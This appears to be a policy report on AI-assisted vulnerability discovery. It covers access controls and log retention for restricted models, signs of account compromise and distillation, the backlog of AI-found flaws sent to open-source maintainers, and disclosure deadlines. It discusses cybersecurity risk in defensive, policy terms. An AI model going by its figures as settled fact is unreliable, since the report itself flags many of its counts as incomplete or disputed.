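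Organisations only attest that they have these controls. A hospital could sign in good faith and still have one forgotten laptop that doesn't comply. The engineer writing in TechRadar wants each organisation to trace every route to the model, including those open to the vendor's support staff, contractors and integration partners. The April incident involved a route of this kind.

### Who keeps the logs

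A reviewer often can't tell from one request whether the user is attacking or defending. Anthropic wants 30 days of records from its strongest models because a campaign may become visible only across many requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has used such records to catch several thieves who were using customers' accounts to attack those customers, so the logs protect participants as well as the public. Even 30 days may be too short, because the contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and the first records could be gone by the time a breach is discovered.

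The developer's log contains copies of participants' source code, system plans and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so a break-in at the developer could expose many participants' secrets at once. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that when Anthropic released the two models in June, its retention rule overrode its existing agreements to keep no data. Some organisations are now exempt from the rule, which protects their code but makes it harder for Anthropic to find misuse of their accounts.

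Anthropic's planned compromise, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would keep the records in storage that the participant controls. It isn't generally available yet. Anthropic normally requires that its staff can review what the automatic filters flag, so staff would presumably still need some access to that storage. A participant could reasonably ask for a record of each time staff used that access.

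The developer also needs a guarantee that nobody at the participant can alter the records during the retention period, because an insider or intruder who controls the storage could delete the evidence against them. The model shouldn't have access to the records either. If two hundred participants each hold their own logs, a break-in somewhere is more likely than with a single store, but each break-in exposes only one participant's flaws rather than everyone's.

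### How the risk grows with the number of participants

If each of N participants independently has probability p of having an account compromised in a year, the probability of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an illustrative p of 1%, that probability is 39% with 50 participants and 87% with 200. A programme with 200 participants could lower it to 39% by reducing p to about 0.25%.

Seat limits lower the chance that an organisation loses an account. By the same formula, if each user has a 0.1% chance of losing an account in a year, an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance.

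The formula assumes that a compromise at one participant doesn't make one at another more or less likely, but real participants share suppliers, login services and software. In the extreme case, if 200 participants could be compromised only through one shared login service, and that service had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of any compromise would be 1% instead of 87%, but all 200 would lose their accounts together. The formula also gives every participant the same p, although a few careless ones may account for most of the risk, and it leaves out the developer's own staff and suppliers.

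The harm from a compromised participant depends on how much an attacker can do before someone notices. If a programme has 50 participants, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and takes two weeks to detect an intruder, attackers get an average of seven days of use a year. With 200 participants, the chance of at least one compromise rises to 87%, but if detection takes one day, attackers get an average of only two days. A developer can therefore widen access and still reduce the risk if it also detects intruders faster.

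The larger programme also has 150 more organisations repairing their software, and each repair removes a flaw that attackers could have used, whichever model they have. Wider access is harder to justify if the new participants find flaws faster than they can fix them, because they then take on the risks of a leak and a larger store of unfixed flaws without much of the benefit.

### Signs of a leak and the first steps

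A developer or participant should investigate if it sees any of these:

- a login from an unfamiliar device or place, or a session that continues after the user has logged out
- a sudden rise in use or cost, or very small requests from a new source, which can mean that someone is testing a stolen key
- work on software that the participant neither owns nor has a reason to examine
- many similar requests across several accounts, especially requests for the model's reasoning, which suggest distillation
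- someone opening or downloading many flaw reports outside their own work
- attacks on a flaw that only the programme is supposed to know about
- offers to sell access, or a tip from outside

No single sign proves a leak. An attack on an unpublished flaw can result from rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw independently. A careful intruder may also leave none of the technical signs, as the Discord group tried to do, so a developer needs a well-known address for tips and someone to read them, including at weekends.

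The first step is to suspend the affected account. Staff have to change its password, revoke its keys and end its open sessions, because a thief with a copied session doesn't need the password. They should save the logs at the same time. TechRadar's engineer advises practising these steps before the model is given any sensitive data. If the logs show that the intruder went no further, suspending one account is better than suspending the whole organisation, since the rest of the team may be in the middle of a repair.

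Next, the developer and the participant should tell each other about the intrusion, then tell the makers of any software whose unfixed flaws the intruder could have read about. Other participants that use the same supplier or login service also need a warning, even before the cause is known.

The participant then has to speed up fixes for the exposed flaws. It should list every unfixed flaw the account could reach and assume attackers know about all of them. Flaws that have a working exploit and affect systems open to the internet come first. The software's maker may be able to offer a temporary workaround while it tests a patch. The usual wait before publishing a flaw may no longer protect anyone.

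Suspending accounts achieves little if someone has stolen the model's parameters. Attackers can then use the model to search any code they can get for flaws, including ones the programme hasn't found yet. The developer would have to tell participants that their head start is over, and give the model to other defenders who are still waiting for it.

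## Checking findings and getting them fixed

The surest way to protect a store of findings is to fix the software, because a stolen report of a flaw loses its value once users have installed the fix. Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. By late May 2026, Anthropic's search of open-source code had found 23,019 possible flaws and led to 97 known patches.

### The steps and who pays for them

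Anthropic's search is the best-documented case, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard. It has engaged six outside security firms to check what its models find. The work divides roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | A security firm, sometimes Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Rate its severity | The model, then the firm, then sometimes the maintainer | Anthropic, then the maintainer in time |
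| Remove duplicates | Anthropic, with maintainers catching the rest | Anthropic and the maintainer |
| Look for an existing fix | Anthropic or the firm | Anthropic |
| Write the report and reach the maintainer | The firm, or Anthropic if it reports directly | Anthropic |
| Write, test and release the fix | The maintainer | The maintainer, an employer or a grant |
| Install the fix | Everyone who runs the software | Each user |

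A tester reproduces a flaw by triggering it again on the affected version. A crash alone doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose a stricter test in which the attack should work on the vulnerable version, a harmless input should not have the same effect, and the attack should fail on a fixed version if there is one.

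Severity ratings help people decide which reports to read first, but Claude's ratings are too high. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck looked at published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic doesn't publish the component scores behind Claude's ratings, so outsiders can't tell where the model goes wrong.

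Duplicate reports pile up when many people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that duplicates had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic also creates some duplicates. Its total of reported flaws fell between October and November, mainly because many reports turned out to duplicate its other findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

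The longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely it is that someone has already fixed the flaw. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) lists 18 published flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them. It also describes an OpenSSL flaw for which the security company Aisle had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

A security firm can confirm that a bug exists, but the maintainer knows best whether it matters. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, the data transfer tool. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug, and one a vulnerability.

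Releasing a fix creates more work for users, many of whom run older versions that need an adapted patch. Kumari reports in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component. They estimated that 285,000 applications might need repair, at 20 hours and $2,500 each, for a total of $712.5 million. The two companies sell such repairs, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the cost of writing the patch.

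### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic gave its first detailed count on May 22. After the first row, these figures cover only flaws rated high or critical:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 68.9% |
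| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 48.4% |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% |

No one had yet checked more than 70% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. These flaws may well be real, so the 28.2% figure measures the checkers' progress, not the model's accuracy.

The 48.4% figure is too high because Anthropic's 530 reports include about 175 findings that nobody had checked, which were sent because some maintainers asked for raw findings. About 355 had passed the checks, or roughly a third of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic said it still had 827 confirmed high or critical flaws to report.

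The last rate, 14.2%, understates the share of the 530 flaws that maintainers will eventually fix. In May, Anthropic had sent many of its reports only recently, and most were still within the usual 90 days before publication. If a finder sends 100 reports a week and maintainers patch each flaw exactly eight weeks later, they will have patched only 200 of 1,000 flaws after ten weeks, or 20%, even though they will eventually patch them all. The count also misses some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the change itself.

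Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include flaws that already have a patch, so an early figure leaves out those that take longer to fix.

The later totals show that much of the problem was timing. They cover all severities, so the comparable May figures are those in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the dashboard at the time.

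| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, so the May figure was too early to judge by. But timing explains only part of the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share without a patch could be higher, because many of the 629 patches must be for later reports, or somewhat lower, because Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals and doesn't know about every patch.

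By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them through this route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real, so the maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing those.

### Which rate answers which question

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

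Around the start of September, Garrity counted 2,736 entries on the ledger, compared with 26,153 findings in total. Anthropic had marked 202 of these entries as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not fixed, 191 as not yet reported, and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate.

The 202 fixes are 0.8% of all the model's findings. That rate can help someone decide whether to pay for more searching or more fixing. It is a poor measure of how well the model or the maintainers performed, because most of the findings were guesses that nobody had checked or sent to the maintainers.

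The same fixes make up 7.4% of ledger entries, which measures progress on the flaws Anthropic had committed to disclosing. Entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or not yet sent are better left out when judging how maintainers respond. Maintainers had fixed 8.8% of the remaining 2,298 entries.

All three rates may be too low. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, more than twice the ledger's number. Anthropic keeps a flaw's details hidden until its disclosure period ends, which might explain some of the difference, but Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts. He also found that the number of CVEs differed between parts of the site.

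Anthropic claims that over 90% of checked findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will never fix, so it doesn't show that the reports are useful. Garrity's objection to the claim is weaker. He cites the ledger, which had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, but this doesn't test the claim, because withdrawn entries were only 9% of the ledger and some of them concerned real flaws that were already known.

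### What maintainers face

The maintainers' problem changed during 2026. In January, Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, because poor AI-written reports had overwhelmed the project. By April, he said the poor reports had stopped and he was getting more and more "really good security reports", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

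In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that cites an invented function but has to think about a plausible bug. The curl maintainers' month-long break from security reports ended on August 3.

Maintainers of other projects report similar pressure. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault that reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

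Maintainers also still receive poor submissions. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated. Burnout was their biggest worry about AI-assisted work. The survey relies on people's own estimates and covers ordinary code changes as well as security fixes, but the same maintainers have to handle both.

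### Coalitions, money and ready-made fixes

In June, the Linux Foundation and about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites to coordinate repairs to critical open-source software. A shared response team will take in reports, remove duplicates and work with each project on a fix. The Linux Foundation (2026) says Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer.

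Each member pays fees and lends Akrites one to ten engineers, so 20 members would supply 20 to 200. In August its technology chief, Christopher Robinson, said that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. The team was still testing its platform then, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Robinson didn't say how many flaws Akrites had helped to fix.

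Athena, another coalition launched in June, gives fixes to its own members first. Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, runs it with banks and technology firms. Members send in flaws they have found with restricted models, and Chainguard removes duplicates, checks for existing fixes and writes patches. It gives members the repaired versions privately for 30 days before disclosure.

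Chainguard's chief executive claimed at the launch that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. These patches can't be compared with Anthropic's 629 fixes, which the projects themselves released to everyone. A private patch protects Athena's members while other users wait. Anyone who obtains a copy can also use the changed lines to help locate the flaw.

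Red Hat's Lightwell is a commercial service that adapts fixes to the older software versions its customers run. By October it had repaired over 400 flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Red Hat also coordinates its fixes with the original projects.

Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, can pay for maintainers' time. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security, which Alpha-Omega manages with the Open Source Security Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega is also providing seed money for Akrites and has partnered with Anthropic to help maintainers triage reports. The $12.5 million would employ about 83 engineers for a year at an illustrative $150,000 each.

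Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for maintainers is nominally almost three times as large, but it consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits help projects whose maintainers have time to supervise the model while it drafts and tests fixes, but they don't pay anyone to read the results. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner has a similar limit, because no human reviews its reports before maintainers get them.

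The best results so far come from sending fewer reports and attaching fixes to them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft searched six projects, including the image editor ImageMagick. The system produced 9,791 findings. The companies removed duplicates, sorted the rest automatically and had security specialists check them, then sent 99 private reports with proposed fixes. Maintainers had fixed 55 of these by November 15, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.

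OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme also sends patches and works with maintainers throughout. By its own count, it has developed and tested 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458 (69%). These figures come from *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit*, an Albanian article relaying CyberScoop's reporting.

Both rates are far above Anthropic's 12.4%, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. GitHub and Microsoft dealt with only six projects and sent only 1% of what their system found, and some of the other 99% may have been real flaws. OpenAI's rate covers only patches it managed to write, which leaves out flaws that were too hard to fix.

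It's also unclear how much the attached fixes helped. Stenberg says that AI-written reports rarely contain a fix, but that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. So at curl, carefully checking a report before sending it would save more time than attaching a patch. A patch might help more in a project whose maintainers don't know the affected code well. A trial that sent similar checked reports with and without fixes could separate the effect of the fix from that of the check.

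Aspen Digital notes that most of the coalitions don't give maintainers a share in governance, so the people who fix the vulnerabilities may have no say in how many reports arrive or which come first.

### When a backlog grows without limit

Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week, and its count of patches rose by about 23. The number of reported flaws with no known patch therefore grew by about 126 a week, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers will have rejected some of these, so fewer are waiting for a patch, but that number is growing too.

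For a single project, suppose that λ reports arrive each week and the team can deal with μ. The number it can deal with is the hours it has each week divided by the hours each report takes. Starting from a backlog of B₀, the backlog after t weeks is

B(t) = B₀ + (λ − μ)t

for as long as any reports are waiting. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows without limit, however hard the team works. Even if the two are equal on average, the team falls behind in busy weeks and can't use a quiet week to deal with reports that haven't arrived yet.

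A team with 40 hours a week for security reports can handle eight a week if each takes five hours. If 12 arrive each week, the backlog grows by four a week. The table shows what happens if a coordinator removes the 30% of reports that Robinson estimates are duplicates, or if attached fixes cut the time per report to four hours. All the other numbers are illustrative.

| | Arriving per week | Dealt with per week | Backlog after a year |
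|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 | 8 | 208 |
| Duplicates removed | 8.4 | 8 | 21 |
| Fixes attached | 12 | 10 | 104 |
| Both | 8.4 | 10 | No lasting backlog |

The two remedies control the backlog only when used together. Without help, the backlog reaches 104 reports after six months. A team that takes reports in order would then need 13 weeks to get to a new one, about as long as the usual 90-day wait before publication. The team can take the most serious reports first only if the severity ratings are right.

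A sudden batch of reports can leave even a team that normally keeps up with a long backlog. The team in the last row has room for only 1.6 extra reports a week, so if a finder sent it 100 at once, it would need more than a year to catch up.

### How fast to report

The case for reporting every finding immediately is that maintainers can't fix a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker with a similar model may find it at any time. Immediate reporting also leaves the finder holding fewer unreported flaws that could leak or be stolen. Garrity calculated in June that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate flaws, and he expected others to find many of the same ones in that time.

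This works for organisations with paid staff who fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Volunteers who receive hundreds of reports at once may stop reading them. Some projects already refuse AI-generated reports, so they will also miss any that describe critical flaws.

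Sending only checked findings moves work from maintainers to the finder, who has more capacity for it. Checking helps mainly by correcting inflated severity ratings and by catching duplicates and flaws that already have a fix. Removing false alarms helps less. The outside firms found that 94.2% of the findings they checked were real, so discarding the others shortens the queue by only about 6%. Checking also delays reports, and the firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November.

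If a finder sends reports only as fast as a project can handle them, the backlog builds up with the finder instead of the project. Users are just as exposed either way, and a thief who breaks into the finder's store gets flaws from many projects. But pacing lets the finder send the worst flaws first and hold back those that would otherwise have waited in the project's inbox.

The best policy combines the three. A finder should send a confirmed critical flaw immediately, with a fix if it has one, even if the project has a backlog. It should send less serious findings in checked batches, at a rate the maintainers have agreed to, and send raw output only to projects that ask for it. If it keeps finding flaws in a project faster than the agreed rate lets it report them, it should spend less on searching that project's code and more on engineers to help repair it.

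## Setting the timetable for disclosure

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide how long to keep it secret. Many finders set a deadline and publish the flaw when it passes, even if there is no patch. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, both announced shorter deadlines. They argued that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while it is still secret.

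### From full disclosure to 90 days

A finder could tell everyone about a flaw immediately, or never tell anyone. According to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, earlier research found that neither extreme was best for society. Researchers who favoured immediate publication, known as full disclosure, thought vendors would ignore private reports. Critics objected that full disclosure helped attackers before users could defend themselves.

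CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, chose a compromise. On October 9, 2000, it adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It continued to withhold exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, researchers feel they must release them themselves to force vendors to act.

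For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose a vulnerability. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), Google's vulnerability research team. Google set up the team in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published its details. Other finders then adopted the same deadline.

Google (2015) reported early results only for bugs that vendors had already fixed. Vendors had fixed 85% of 154 bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 bugs filed since the start of October 2014. Leaving out unfixed bugs could have inflated these rates. Google published the figures in February, so a bug filed after mid-November could count only if its vendor had fixed it within 90 days.

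Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) during a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 (3%) without a patch.

Most vendors could therefore meet the deadline, but that doesn't prove the deadline made them faster. Project Zero says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled how often it released security updates, but other things changed in those years too. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) provide better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that once a flaw became public, the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

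### What the main policies require

Anthropic has so far used a disclosure deadline of 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, which it described in May as the industry's convention. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for reports sent from January 1, 2027. The deadline will be 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. Once there is a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

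Anthropic's new rules, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allow a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress and asks for one. Anthropic will also negotiate a timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

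Project Zero used to publish a flaw 30 days after it was patched, if the patch arrived within the 90-day deadline. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that Project Zero replaced this rule in November with "Full X", under which it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it. X is now 90, and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the 14-day extension. It will publish earlier if the vendor asks or if someone else has already released the details.

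Exceptions that give vendors more time are rare. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor chips that stayed private for 216 days.

CERT/CC is more flexible. It may publish sooner if a threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. OpenAI sets no deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without consent if it can't reach the maintainer, if the maintainer is unlikely to act, or if publishing is essential to protect users or the public. This is close to the practice Google gave up, except that OpenAI can overrule a maintainer who delays.

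Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw that nobody is exploiting yet. Counting from the report, and without extensions, its technical details would become public on these days:

| Policy | Patch on day 14 | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | About day 59 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | Day 44 | Day 30 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
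| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| OpenAI | When the maintainer agrees | No set day |

Under Anthropic's new rules, the details of an unpatched flaw come out two weeks earlier than those of a flaw that is patched promptly. This gives maintainers a reason to hurry and users a month to install the patch. Project Zero's new rule has the opposite effect for now. Project Zero would previously have published the details of the promptly patched flaw on day 44, but will now wait until day 90. If a vendor takes all 90 days to release a patch, its users have no time to install it before the details come out.

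If attackers started using the flaw on day 10, Anthropic and Project Zero would both aim to publish about a week later. Anthropic may add another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation is stricter and doesn't consider a maintainer's need for more time a sufficient reason to delay, because every day without a warning adds to the harm. CERT/CC and OpenAI can also publish early in such cases but don't set a number of days.

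There is a good case for speed when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, since secrecy then mainly prevents users from protecting themselves. Even so, Project Zero has made exceptions for four such flaws, which it published after 23 to 101 days.

Anthropic hasn't always enforced its own deadline. In November it acknowledged that it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days and didn't say how many flaws were overdue. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. This could exempt many findings, because outside firms had not checked most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, though its own staff may have reviewed some of the unchecked ones.

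### When secrecy protects users

Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) compares how much publication helps defenders with how much it helps attackers. A hidden trap can protect a building because an intruder may get only one attempt. Hiding weaknesses in software is less effective, since attackers can test their own copy as often as they like and share what they learn. Secrecy becomes less useful still when AI lets attackers run those tests with less effort. But AI also helps more attackers exploit whatever a finder publishes, so Swire's comparison doesn't favour secrecy or publication without estimates of how large these effects are.

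Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) questioned whether finding flaws is worthwhile. If a program contains so many flaws that fixing some barely reduces the number left, and nobody else was likely to find those particular ones, then publishing them mostly helps attackers target people who haven't installed the patch. Rescorla found little evidence that the number left was falling. His argument is much weaker if other people are likely to find the same flaws.

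*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that pays for the patch but bears only part of its users' losses, so it releases the patch later than would be best for everyone. A disclosure deadline can correct this delay. The best length depends on how the vendor responds to the deadline and how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own.

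Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, examined a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20% for more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from public bug records. These rates are equivalent to about 0.5% a month for the first study and 1.3% to 1.8% for the second.

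If the chance of rediscovery is m each month, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within t months is 1 − (1 − m)^t. To illustrate, a flaw kept secret for three months has a 6% chance of rediscovery if m is 2%, and a 49% chance if m is 20%. Not every finder is an attacker, and some will report the flaw to the same maintainer. If m is 20% and half of the finders are attackers, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within three months is 27%.

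The risk that someone else will rediscover an unpatched flaw isn't enough to justify publishing it. Even if 20% of the flaws still secret were rediscovered each month, about half would remain secret after three months, whereas publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker. A shorter deadline has to get other flaws fixed soon enough to outweigh the harm from that exposure.

Take 100 flaws that vendors would patch after two months under a long deadline. With a one-month deadline, suppose that vendors patch 85 of them after one month and still need two months for the other 15, which the finder publishes unpatched. The table shows how many flaws someone else would know about before the patch:

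| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Long deadline | One-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 17 |
| 20% | 36 | 32 |

The shorter deadline does a lot of harm at the lower rate and a little good at the higher one. In this example, the two deadlines are equally good when the share of flaws that vendors fail to fix by the short deadline equals the monthly chance of rediscovery. If that chance is 20%, the one-month deadline is better only if vendors meet it for more than 80 of the 100 flaws.

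The calculation treats publication and a single rediscovery as equally bad. Publication is usually worse because it reaches many more attackers, but it also warns users, who may be able to turn off the faulty feature until a patch arrives.

### Whether AI has made rediscovery more common

Anthropic says it is seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve, and Silvanovich says AI has raised the risk of several parties finding the same bug, but neither gives a figure. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. If other teams have sped up as much, they will find the same flaws as each other more often, unless there are as many flaws as Rescorla feared.

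By August, about 30% of the reports sent to Akrites were duplicates, which also suggests that rediscovery is common. That isn't a monthly rate, and it comes from defenders who run similar tools on the same popular projects. Attackers may search different software, but they have started to automate the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* mentions that Google found an attackers' tool, exploit_agent, built to research flaws and weaponize them.

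This evidence makes it likely that the 2017 rates are now too low, at least for widely used open-source code. It doesn't show whether the true rate is closer to 3% or 20% a month, and by the calculation above, the case for a 30-day deadline depends on which is right.

Anthropic could use its public ledger, which records when it committed to each finding, to help estimate how often other people find the same flaws. For flaws it has confirmed but not yet reported, it could publish the share that others report or fix in each month of waiting. That share would be a minimum, because it would miss attackers who keep their discoveries secret.

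### What a patch reveals

Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch by comparing the old code with the new. Project Zero considers a public change to source code usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody marks the change as a security fix. By that standard, OpenBSD disclosed a flaw when it published a "reliability fix" in March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic explained the flaw.

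AI shortens the time it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the claims of security researcher Himanshu Anand, who thinks the assumptions behind the 90-day disclosure deadline no longer hold. The 30-minute figure is one researcher's result, not an average over many patches. Silvanovich considers it a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers' behavior to assume they have an exploit as soon as a patch is released.

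ExploitBench suggests that zero was too pessimistic for well-protected software in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview fully exploited fewer than half of the test's flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even when it was given both the flaw and the patch. But most software is easier to attack than V8, and models have improved since. Someone deciding when to install a patch should assume that attackers will have an exploit the same day.

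A fast patch protects people who install it quickly but can increase the danger for everyone else. A company whose browsers update overnight gains from a patch on day 14. A hospital that can stop its machines for updates only once a quarter may be worse off for several weeks, because attackers who didn't know about the flaw can now learn about it. Silvanovich wants vendors to shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation, or to protect users in other ways, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable part of a program.

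Secrecy can also fail before the patch is out. An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw private until a set date, and anyone who knows about the flaw before then could leak it. In October 2026, the PHP Foundation fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Syed and Khan report that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, saw attempts to exploit them before public disclosure but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems.

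The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the embargo. Either way, website owners faced attacks before any public warning. A finder who sees such attempts should switch to the seven-day rule without waiting to learn how the attackers learned of the flaws.

### How short a deadline vendors can meet

When vendors miss a shorter deadline, their users bear most of the risk. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. Its new policy is based on the belief that AI has made that work much faster. If a model can build an exploit from a patch almost at once, it can probably do the same with a detailed report of an unpatched flaw. Faster exploit development therefore makes both long secrecy and missed deadlines more dangerous.

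If Project Zero had not offered its old 14-day extension and vendors had fixed flaws no faster, they would have missed its 90-day deadline in 15% of cases instead of 3%. The share would be higher with a 60-day deadline and higher still with a 30-day one. CERT/CC thinks even 45 days is hard for a large organisation and that a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem".

Vendors' release schedules also complicate disclosure deadlines. Microsoft normally publishes its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so consecutive releases can be 35 days apart. If a flaw is reported the day after one release, a 30-day deadline could expire before the next.

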